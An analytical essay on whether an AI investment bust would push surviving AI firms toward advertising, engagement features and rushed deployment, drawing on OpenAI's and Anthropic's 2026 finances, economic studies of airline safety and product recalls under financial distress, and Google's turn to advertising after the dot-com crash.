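# Would an AI investment bust push the surviving firms toward advertising, engagement and rushed deployment?

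## The argument and how AI firms are funded

An AI investment bust would be a sharp, lasting fall in the money that investors and lenders are willing to put into AI, usually with a fall in share prices. AI companies have so far paid for much of their growth with this money, buying chips and data-centre capacity years before the income they are expected to produce. If the money stopped, the surviving firms would have to depend mainly on revenue from customers. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether that would make AI products more or less dangerous.

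The pessimistic argument has four steps.

1. Capital becomes scarce. Investors pay less for new shares or buy none, and lenders charge more.
2. Firms need revenue sooner than they had planned.
3. They choose the products that pay soonest. The candidates are advertising; companion AI, meaning chatbots that a firm sells as a friend, partner or character to talk with; looser usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a firm's models; and faster launches of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools rather than only answering.
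4. Those products are less safe than what the firms would otherwise have sold.

The optimistic argument starts from the same place.

1. Capital becomes scarce.
2. Competition slackens. Weaker developers close or sell themselves, and the rest cannot afford to train bigger models as often.
3. Firms have more time for safety work, because the race has eased. A race here means competition in which each developer gives up some safety work so as not to fall behind the others.

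The pessimistic and optimistic arguments could both be right, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. The pessimistic argument is about a firm's relationship with its funders, the optimistic one is about its relationship with its rivals, and a bust would affect both relationships. It could slow the training of more capable models and also lead firms to fill their existing models with advertising.

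Each also has a step that needs more support than it usually gets. Revenue pressure, the need to show more income soon, does not by itself determine what a firm will sell. A firm short of money can raise prices, cut spending or seek business customers, and it will tend to sell to the people it already reaches. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026), and advertisers will pay for an audience of that size. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). It has much less to offer an advertiser, so the same shortage of money could push the two firms in different directions.

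The doubtful step in the optimistic argument is that competition would slacken. This requires the funding shortage to hit most of the leading developers at about the same time. If only one of them runs short, its rivals keep their pace, and it has to compete with them on less money.

### Where the money comes from

Outside investors are the funding source most exposed to a bust. OpenAI is still private and sells them stakes in funding rounds. Dina (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that the likely backers of OpenAI's latest round include the Emirati state-backed fund MGX and the American firms Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic instead listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

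Some investors are also suppliers. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing from companies including Google and Broadcom. Part of the investment will presumably return to the investors as orders. In a bust, suppliers could lose sales and so have less to invest.

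A parent company can fund AI work in place of outside investors. Google and Meta pay for theirs largely from the profits of older businesses, chiefly advertising, and could continue to do so even if venture capital were no longer available. Stock market sentiment still affects them, though. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 12% in one day in late October after it reported results.

Anthropic has a credit line and has issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Long contracts for computing capacity are much like debt, because the payments fall due whether or not the expected revenue arrives. By April 2026 OpenAI had committed to buy $600 billion of data-centre capacity, about half of it from Oracle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). The same article cited a Wall Street Journal report that Sarah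 Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told executives the company might struggle to finance its data centres if revenue did not grow fast. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait".

The rest comes from customers. Subscribers pay a fixed fee but can leave, and the Journal's sources said ChatGPT was struggling with cancellations early in 2026. Business customers often pay by use, so income from them can drop as soon as they use the models less or a rival undercuts the price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic attributed a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to lower prices and contractual discounts. OpenAI expected half of its sales to come from business customers by the end of 2026. It also sells advertising in ChatGPT, which brings in money from users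 who pay nothing.

### Run rate and OpenAI's runway

AI firms usually report their revenue as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a year. A firm that took in $4 billion in November has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. There is no standard method for calculating a run rate. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A run rate makes a fast-growing firm's revenue look larger, but it can also turn one weak month into an alarming annual figure.

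OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays this figure from the Wall Street Journal, which cited anonymous sources and attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. Before the stall, the run rate had doubled in about six months, from $24 billion in late March.

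Costs have risen as well. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's expected cash burn (cash spent minus cash received) at $45 billion for 2026, roughly 80% above the earlier forecast, and at another $40 billion for 2027. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that article, adds that OpenAI burned $8 billion in all of 2025 and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the increase was therefore expected later in the year, as OpenAI paid for large computing contracts and for the development of its own chip and a consumer device.

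Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina reported that by the end of October the company had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Five weeks later, OpenAI was still struggling to fill the smaller round, according to Forlini.

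How urgent is this? The usual measure is runway, the time a firm can operate before its cash runs out:

runway in months = cash in hand ÷ cash lost per month

Neither OpenAI's cash nor its rate of loss is certain. 杨 puts its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which may include more than cash. The table shows how long each amount would last at four rates of loss.

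| Assumption | Cash lost per month | Runway from $100 billion | Runway from $130 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average for all of 2026 ($45 billion over 12 months) | $3.75 billion | 27 months | 35 months |
| Average for April to December 2026 ($41.3 billion over 9 months) | $4.6 billion | 22 months | 28 months |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 ($40 billion over 12 months) | $3.3 billion | 30 months | 39 months |
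| 2027 with revenue stuck at $50 billion and no costs saved | $7.9 billion | 13 months | 16 months |

The last row depends on OpenAI's revenue forecast. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion it expects for 2026, and presumably counted on that revenue when it forecast a $40 billion burn. If revenue were only $50 billion and costs did not change, the $55 billion shortfall would raise the burn to $95 billion. The actual increase would be smaller, because serving fewer customers costs less and managers would cut spending. Still, how long OpenAI's cash lasts depends far more on whether revenue keeps growing than on whether the company fills the rest of a $20 billion round. The full $20 billion would cover only about five months of losses at the 2026 rate.

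On any of these assumptions, OpenAI could pay its bills for at least a year. The pressure on it in late 2026 came more from missed targets, hesitant investors and a stock market listing planned for 2027 than from a shortage of cash. In December, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff to put near-term revenue first and gave the planned listing as a reason.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

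Anthropic, by contrast, raised $93.5 billion in its listing, which closed on November 20. The company received $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Many news reports give a lower total, such as the $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), because they leave out the extra shares that the banks running the sale exercised their option to buy.

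At the end of September, before the listing, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its proceeds from the listing and the $26.0 billion private sale bring the total to about $264 billion, before fees and anything earned or spent since. Anthropic had also used little of the money it had raised earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand.

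The runway formula does not apply to Anthropic, because the firm was not losing cash. In the third quarter, it had $17 billion of revenue and a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion. It reported an operating loss of $567 million, but that included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which cost no cash in the quarter. OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That loss includes pay in shares, so it also overstates the cash the company lost.

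Anthropic is exposed through its contracts, which commit it to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion (including that first part) by the end of 2030, and the remainder by 2045. Anthropic must therefore pay an average of about $9.7 billion a month between October 2027 and the end of 2030, compared with average revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. The new capacity will replace some of the expensive short-term computing it rents now, and its cash would cover a large part of the gap, but the plan works only if sales keep growing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". If demand for its products levelled off, Anthropic could come under revenue pressure in 2028 or 2029 even without investors withdrawing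 any money.

### One firm under pressure

The figures for early December 2026 show pressure on OpenAI, not an industry-wide bust. In the same month that OpenAI failed to fill a $20 billion round, Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing in history, and on December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Even OpenAI's reluctant investors were discussing valuing the company at more than a trillion dollars.

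There were signs of wider strain. At the end of October the Nasdaq index stood 7.8% below its record, and on December 4 the news about OpenAI's revenue helped pull down other AI shares. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, lost 12% that day, and Nvidia lost 8%, though Nvidia also faced a difficult Senate hearing. A few bad weeks are not enough to show a lasting decline. Some of OpenAI's trouble may also reflect Anthropic's success, since the two companies draw on similar investors.

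OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence of how a leading AI firm acts when it needs revenue sooner, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a bust would ease competition, because OpenAI's main rivals still have plenty of money.

### Three tests

Many AI firms have done things that fit the pessimistic argument, but a list of them would prove little. Three tests help sort the cases.

A product on sale, a rewritten rule or a shortened testing period is stronger evidence that a firm has changed its behavior than a forecast that it will turn to advertising or a memo about its priorities.

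A firm may turn to advertising or rush a launch even when capital is plentiful, because advertising is profitable in good times too and a rich firm may want to beat a rival. The timing of a change can help show whether scarce capital caused it, as can a comparison with other firms. If well-funded firms made the same change in the same months, a shortage of money is a poor explanation. OpenAI was already building its advertising business before investors trimmed its funding round in October, so that shortfall cannot be why it started, although it may affect how far the company goes.

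A shift toward advertising, engagement and rushed deployment could harm only users, or it could also raise the risk of catastrophe or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A chatbot that steers someone toward a sponsor's product, or keeps a lonely person talking late into the night, can harm that person without raising the larger risk. An agent that a firm releases after too little testing, with access to other people's computers, can do damage well beyond the customer who bought it.

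## How a shortage of money changes decisions about quality and safety

A firm with plenty of cash may still prefer a small sum next year to a larger one in three years' time. Its choice depends on the return that its funders demand. If they want 15% a year, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth about 87 cents to the firm now, and a dollar that arrives later is worth less. The standard formula is:

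present value = income ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that funders demand, and t is the number of years until the income arrives.

Suppose an AI firm has enough engineers for only one of two projects. One would bring in $1 billion in six months, the other $2 billion in three years.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 billion in six months | Present value of $2 billion in three years |
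| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $0.93 billion | $1.32 billion |
| 25% | $0.89 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 32% | $0.87 billion | $0.87 billion |
| 40% | $0.85 billion | $0.73 billion |

The slow project is worth much more than the fast one at a discount rate of 15%, but less at 40%. The two are worth the same at about 32%, the rate at which money doubles in the two and a half years between the two payments.

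Only a severe bust would push the discount rate that far. Suppose investors expect a firm to reach a certain value in five years and pay a price today that would earn them 15% a year. If they then demanded 32% a year for the same expected value, they would pay only half as much. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's cut in its asking valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion would raise the annual return only to about 17.6%.

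The risk of failure acts like a higher discount rate, because income that arrives after a firm has closed is worth nothing to its owners. If funders want a 15% return and the firm has a 13% chance of closing each year, the two projects are worth about the same. If the firm has only two years of cash and nobody will lend to it at any interest rate, it cannot wait three years for income.

Safety work usually costs money now and saves money later, so it is harder to justify when a firm requires a higher return. For example, testing might cost $100 million and prevent an expected loss of $200 million three years from now. If the firm requires a 15% annual return, preventing that loss is worth $132 million today, more than the testing costs. At 40%, it is worth only $73 million, and the testing is no longer worth funding. At any rate, this calculation leaves out losses to people outside the firm.

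However, a firm can bring in money quickly without making its products less safe. Raising prices, for example, works at least as fast as launching a new advertising product. The formula explains why a firm short of capital would hurry, but not why it would pick one quick product over another.

### The Brockman memo

In a memo to OpenAI's staff on December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman replaced the number of users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main metric. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report on the memo, explains the term as expected future revenue discounted to its present value. Brockman asked all staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and he wanted most projects to aim for about six months rather than two years.

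Constantin reported that he gave a technological reason for the short horizon, writing "Two years is an eternity in AI". A firm with unlimited money might also choose a short horizon, since a product that takes two years to build may be obsolete by the time it is released. The memo therefore does not show that costlier capital shortened OpenAI's horizon, although its emphasis on revenue fits the present-value argument.

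Brockman also kept some long-term investments. OpenAI would continue to invest in using AI to develop drugs, and its most sustained investment would be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier. He expected those models to be the most important basis for revenue over the next two years, so this second exception is partly a revenue plan. Staff should accept the pressures that go with "running a disciplined business" but resist those that "get in the way of the mission", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026). This distinction is hard to apply because a sales manager might see an advertising target as discipline while a researcher sees it as an obstacle to the mission.

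Brockman demoted weekly users, a measure of engagement (how much people use a product), because such figures "require a second step to turn into revenue". Staff who are no longer trying to increase user numbers may have less reason to make ChatGPT habit-forming. But only about 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription. The other 1.1 billion contribute to revenue mainly if OpenAI persuades them to subscribe or shows them advertisements, so the new metric could also strengthen the case for more advertising.

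Brockman also tied revenue to how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips, since greater efficiency frees more of them for work that earns money. Safety researchers need chips too, and a manager who follows the memo will see more clearly what their experiments cost in lost sales.

### A coming listing is different from a lack of cash

Brockman expected the listing to bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures. The company can still move the date, whereas a firm running out of cash cannot put off its bills in the same way. OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June, and in August its chief financial officer told staff that it would list in 2027 or earlier if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). A month later, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer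 as AI safety fears mount* (2026).

The two kinds of pressure should also lead to different decisions about costs. A firm preparing to go public wants fast-growing revenue and may spend heavily on things like discounts or marketing to get it. A firm about to run out of cash has to cut that spending, and perhaps its research and safety staff too. OpenAI was behaving much more like the first kind of firm, since its cash burn was rising.

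*万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (凤凰网, 2026), citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed severe or catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for preparedness in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI presented that summer's executive departures as part of streamlining before the listing. Disbanding the team is better evidence than a memo because it is a change in conduct, but the work moved to other teams rather than simply stopping.

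### Why a firm near failure protects its reputation less

Customers often learn the quality of a product only after they have paid, so a seller could cut quality and keep charging the old price until customers notice. The main deterrent is the profit the seller would lose once its reputation was gone.

Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can weaken this restraint. If a firm defaults, its creditors have first claim on the remaining value of its reputation. The owners would therefore pay to maintain quality now, but the creditors might get the benefit. Customers who understand this may not believe the firm's promises of high quality, which lowers the firm's value.

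A simple calculation, which is not Maksimovic and Titman's own model, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a good reputation earns a firm a fixed extra profit every year, starting next year, and the firm would lose all of it by cutting quality. If p is the chance that the firm fails in any year, then:

value of the reputation to the owners = yearly extra profit × (1 − p) ÷ (r + p)

A reputation that brings in an extra $100 million of profit a year is worth $667 million to a firm with a discount rate of 15% and no risk of failure. A 20% yearly chance of failure reduces that to $229 million, and raising the discount rate to 40% as well reduces it to $133 million. A cut in quality that saved $300 million but destroyed the reputation would therefore profit the owners of the fragile firm, though it would lose the safe firm money.

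Maksimovic and Titman found that debt may instead strengthen a firm's incentive to maintain quality if its assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. The owners of a debt-free firm could let quality slip, keep the savings and then sell the buildings and equipment. If the firm has borrowed, creditors take much of the sale price, so the owners have more reason to keep the business going. This argument probably fits AI developers less well, because they rent much of their computing capacity and the chips they do own would lose value in a bust.

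### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines are a good test of these ideas because accidents are hard to hide and even privately held American carriers have to disclose their financial results. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She counted any event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and airlines averaged about 1.3 of these a year. She used a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of rare events, and controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions that affected all airlines in a given year.

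A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (coefficient −0.969, standard error 0.537). It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that some managers are simply good at both profits and safety. The effect was modest, equal to roughly one year of the general decline in accident rates, which were falling by about 7% a year anyway.

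Most of the link came from smaller airlines. The same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents at these airlines, while Rose found no clear effect at the largest. The accident figures alone were too imprecise to establish that difference, but it was clear in reports of incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at large ones. Rose suggested that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, might constrain large airlines more tightly, or that large airlines might have less trouble raising money.

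Rose's main model removes whatever affected all airlines in the same year, so it shows what happens when one airline does worse than the others. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when they all lose their funding together. The result therefore fits OpenAI, which was doing worse than its closest rival in late 2026, better than it fits an industry-wide bust.

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target. For every 10% that its results differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. The period included 915 accidents, and Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. He argued that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it.

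Madsen's result complicates the pessimistic argument, because it implies that an airline in deep financial trouble was safer than one close to meeting its financial targets. His data begin four years after Rose's end, and the two measured finances differently, so both findings could be correct for their own data. But if Madsen's pattern holds for AI firms, the risk is greatest when a firm can just reach a revenue target by launching something early. A firm that has already missed its target by a wide margin may be less tempted to rush.

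In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios tracked mishandled baggage and punctuality at American airlines, distinguishing financial distress from bankruptcy. Quality fell while airlines were in distress, but it was higher in bankruptcy than in distress. One likely reason is that American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend most debt payments while it reorganises, which frees money for winning back customers. On this evidence, quality could suffer more at a firm that struggles for years to avoid bankruptcy than at one that goes bankrupt quickly and reorganises.

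### Debt, recalls and injuries

A firm's weak finances may be the result of its bad products rather than their cause. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, addressed this partly through two natural experiments in which outside events reduced the cash flow of whole industries. They found that firms with more debt or a higher likelihood of financial distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

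Kini and colleagues also compared firms by how much debt they had due when the financial crisis began. Those with more debt due were more likely to have recalls and had them more often. Of all these comparisons, this one most resembles an AI investment bust. Firms had mostly agreed their repayment dates before anyone knew that credit would become scarce, so the dates were partly luck. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to debt due is the computing they have to pay for in the year or two after funding stops.

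A firm short of money might put off a recall. That would make indebted firms look safer than they are, so the true difference in safety could be larger than it appears from recalls.

*Running on Empty?*, a study of American supermarkets, suggests that firms cut quality even when customers can see it. It used the records behind the consumer price index to track out-of-stock products, and found more of them at supermarket firms that took on high debt. An empty shelf loses a sale at once and may send the shopper to a competitor. The heavily indebted firms seem to have accepted this to preserve cash for their debt payments.

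Two studies of workplace injuries help to separate the effects of a cash shortage from those of pressure to meet financial targets. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates at American firms rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and declined when cash flow improved. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that injury rates were higher at firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms in the first group also had heavier workloads and had cut discretionary spending unusually far.

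Caskey and Ozel's finding closely resembles Madsen's, although the industries and targets differed. Their study is also the more relevant of the two injury studies to OpenAI, which by late 2026 had missed an internal revenue target and was preparing for a listing. Once public, OpenAI will face analysts' forecasts every quarter, and so will Anthropic, which has far more cash than it needs for the moment. Ample cash may not protect a firm from this pressure.

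*Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, by Shah, Ball and Netessine, found that how fully a car plant used its capacity was one driver of later recalls. Plants are busiest when demand is strong, so a fall in demand could relieve some of the pressure that leads to faulty cars. An AI bust might similarly ease some of the strain on engineers who have been rushing to launch products, unless managers lay off so many that the rest are busier than before.

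The effect of debt may also depend on how firmly creditors insist on repayment. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China and the United States, builds on earlier evidence that distressed companies invest more where the law gives creditors less power. Some of the AI developers' largest suppliers are also shareholders, and might rather renegotiate a contract than bankrupt a customer they partly own. That would ease the financial pressure on the developers, at least while the suppliers could afford it.

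### What carries over to AI firms

Together, these studies make it likely that an AI firm in financial trouble would spend less on the quality of its products, including their safety. They give much weaker support to the claim that it would turn to advertising or companion chatbots, because the airlines and supermarkets kept providing the same services, only less well. Changing what a firm sells is a different decision, and evidence about it has to come from companies that have faced it.

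The reputation argument applies only to harms that customers eventually notice. If an agent deletes a customer's files or a chatbot gives wrong answers about tax, the customer may leave and warn others. A financially secure firm therefore has a reason to prevent such failures, and financial distress would weaken that reason. Many users, however, enjoy sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their own good. A rich firm that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to remove it, so a shortage of money would make less difference.

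An airline also bears much of the cost of its own accidents. It loses an aircraft, pays claims and may face higher insurance premiums, and its passengers care about safety because their own lives are at risk. The victims of a misused AI model may never have been the developer's customers. Limited liability also caps the owners' losses at the value of their company, however large the harm. A bust would lower that value and leave them with less to lose. The studies of accidents and recalls cannot measure this effect, because none of the failures in them approached the scale of an AI catastrophe.

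Rose's finding about the largest airlines may not apply to the leading AI developers, even though they are also enormous companies. One of her explanations was that the FAA watched the big carriers more closely, and no American agency inspects AI models with comparable powers. If inspection was what protected safety at the big airlines, a large AI firm that ran short of money could behave more like a small airline.

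## Google's advertising business after the dot-com crash

In 2000, Google had to decide what to sell just as funding for internet companies was running out. The Nasdaq index peaked on March 10 of that year, lost a quarter of its value in one week in April and had fallen 78% by October 2002. When the index peaked, Google was a search engine less than two years old, with many users and little revenue. Four years later, it filed to go public as a highly profitable advertising company.

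Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had predicted in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users, in ways that even experts would find hard to detect. They had noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue. They concluded that at least one competitive search engine should be transparent and belong to the academic world.

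### From licences to ads

Google first earned money by licensing its search technology to other websites. It introduced its first ads in the first quarter of 2000, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the prospectus for its listing. Its sales staff sold short text ads that appeared when someone searched for particular words, and advertisers paid each time an ad was shown.

After the April crash, some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, according to *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* (Zuboff, 2019), an extract from her book on what she calls surveillance capitalism. John Doerr and Michael Moritz, whose venture capital firms had put $25 million into Google in 1999, thought the founders were moving too slowly. Brin and Page later described the investors in their prospectus letter as "patient and willing to stay with Google", but founders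 selling shares have little reason to mention past disputes.

Google's accounts suggest that it was under pressure but not desperate. It lost $14.7 million in 2000 and had $19.1 million left at the end of the year. If it was losing cash at roughly the same rate as its accounting loss, that money would have lasted about 16 months, close to the shortest estimates of OpenAI's runway in late 2026. The change in Google's equity implies that it issued roughly $19 million of new shares in 2000, though it may have done so before the crash.

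On October 23, 2000, Google launched AdWords, which let any business write an ad and buy keywords online without a salesperson. Google had tested the system for about a month with some 350 advertisers, according to Search Engine Land. Ads cost $10 to $15 per thousand showings, according to Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000).

On February 20, 2002, Google announced AdWords Select, a new version of AdWords that charged advertisers only when someone clicked on their ads (Google, 2002). The table gives Google's results from its prospectus. Net revenue leaves out the money Google passed on to partner websites, and cash includes short-term investments.

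| Year | Net revenue | Net profit or loss | Cash at end of year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | $0.2 million | −$6.1 million | $20.0 million |
| 2000 | $19.1 million | −$14.7 million | $19.1 million |
| 2001 | $86.4 million | $7.0 million | $33.6 million |
| 2002 | $347.8 million | $99.7 million | $146.3 million |
| 2003 | $961.9 million | $105.6 million | $334.7 million |

Advertising supplied 77% of Google's net revenue in 2001 and 95% in 2003. Google made its first annual profit in 2001, while it still charged advertisers each time an ad was shown, so its financial emergency was over before it began charging by the click.

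The crash also affected Google through its advertisers. Between 12 and 19 dot-com companies, depending on the definition, bought ads in the January 2000 Super Bowl, and only three did a year later. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, from July 2004, describes heavy spending on web advertising in 1999 followed by "a lengthy downturn". *When Small Is Better*, in Dr. Dobb's, connects Google's mid-2000 idea for small text ads with shrunken marketing budgets. Paying by the click would have suited cautious advertisers, because they paid nothing for ads that nobody clicked. Some of what Google did after the crash may have been a response to its customers' shortage of money as much as its own.

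### Why clicks made data on users valuable

Overture, a rival that also sold search ads by the click, ranked them purely by how much each advertiser had agreed to pay, according to Internet News' *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula*. Google combined the price with how often people clicked on the ad. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected income per showing = bid per click × expected click rate

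Suppose two advertisers want the same space. One bids $1.00 a click, and 1% of the people who see its ad click on it, so each showing earns Google 1.0 cent on average. The other bids $0.40, but 4% click, so each showing earns 1.6 cents. Overture would have put the first ad on top, but Google preferred the second, which earned more and was probably also more useful to the person searching.

In practice Google charged less than the full bid, only the minimum an advertiser needed to keep its position. With a single space for sale, the second advertiser has to beat the 1.0 cent per showing that Google would expect from the first advertiser's full bid. It can do so by paying 26 cents a click, which earns Google 1.04 cents per showing. If Google ranked the ads by bid alone and discounted the price in the same way, the first advertiser would win and pay 41 cents a click, and Google would earn only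 0.41 cents per showing.

Nobody knows the click rate in advance, so Google had to estimate it. If Google wrongly expected only 2% of people to click on the second ad, it would value a showing at 0.8 cents and choose the first ad instead. If advertisers paid their full bids, that mistake would cost Google 0.6 cents per showing, or $600,000 over 100 million showings. By 2004 Google was often running hundreds of millions of these auctions a day. Records of past clicks were worth money because they improved its estimates. Under the old pricing, Google earned between 1 and 1.5 cents per showing whether or not anyone clicked, so a good estimate mattered less.

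Google can make these estimates without a file on each user, by counting how many people click on an ad after searching for "running shoes". But personal records can improve the estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of the people who search have looked at running shoes before, and that 10% of them click on the second ad, compared with 2% of everyone else. The average is still 4%, but Google can now show the second ad to the first group and the $1.00 ad to the rest. This raises its average income per showing from 1.6 to 1.75 cents, a gain of about 9%. The example shows why a company that already sells ads by the click would be tempted to keep records on individuals.

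### Zuboff's case that the crash was the cause

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, argues that the crash led Google to use behavioural data for advertising. In her account, Google had used its records of searches and clicks before the crash only to improve its service. In late 2000 the founders treated their investors' alarm as an emergency, gave up their opposition to advertising and told a small team to find more revenue. Google then began using the same records to choose ads. Zuboff calls the data used for advertising "behavioral surplus" because Google did not need it to improve search.

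Her evidence for the pressure is good. She quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote that the venture capitalists "were screaming bloody murder". AdWords appeared six months after the crash. She also reports that Page wanted Google, not the advertisers, to choose the search words that triggered an ad.

Zuboff's evidence about the data is weaker. In April 2002, Google's engineers found that "Carol Brady's maiden name" had become the top search. The searches had come in five bursts, each at 48 minutes past the hour, as a television quiz asked about the character in one American time zone after another. She treats this as a moment when Google grasped how much its data could predict. But the engineers were looking at total numbers of searches, from which they could learn what was on television but nothing about any one person.

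Zuboff also writes that Eric Schmidt, the manager the investors had wanted, shared an office with Amit Patel, an engineer who studied the search records. She acknowledges that we may never know what Schmidt learned from Patel about the data's predictive power.

The best evidence is a 2003 patent application in which three Google computer scientists described how to build profiles of individual users and use them to choose ads. It shows that Google was interested in behavioural targeting years before it openly offered any. However, the application doesn't prove that Google used the invention, and Google made a profit of more than $100 million that year.

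Zuboff's account also has a problem with the order of events. She says Schmidt joined Google a month before the Carol Brady searches, which would be March 2002. According to the prospectus, he became chairman in March 2001 and chief executive that July. If the searches happened in April 2002, they came after Google's first profitable year and two months after it launched AdWords Select, so investors' fears about its survival can hardly explain what Google learned from the searches.

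### Search ads before the crash

Google's founders knew about search advertising before the dot-com crash. In 1998, when capital was plentiful, Brin and Page described advertising as the predominant business model for search engines and mentioned OpenText, a search engine that was reportedly selling the top places in its results. GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, began auctioning search listings by the click that year. Google's pay-per-click system was so similar that Overture sued Google for patent infringement in 2002.

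Google's own first ads seem to predate the crash too, since they date from the first quarter of 2000 and the collapse came in April. The date is uncertain because Google's press release on AdWords, partly reproduced in History of Information's *Google Launches AdWords*, dates the announcement of the earlier programme to August 2000. Google may have sold ads for several months before it publicised them.

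Google would probably have turned to advertising even with more patient investors. In 2001 its licences and other products brought in $19.5 million, while its costs were $75.5 million. By 2003 that revenue had grown to $45.3 million, but advertising brought in about 20 times as much. With more money, Google could have waited longer, perhaps a year or two, but its revenue from licences and other products was far too small to fund a company of the size it became.

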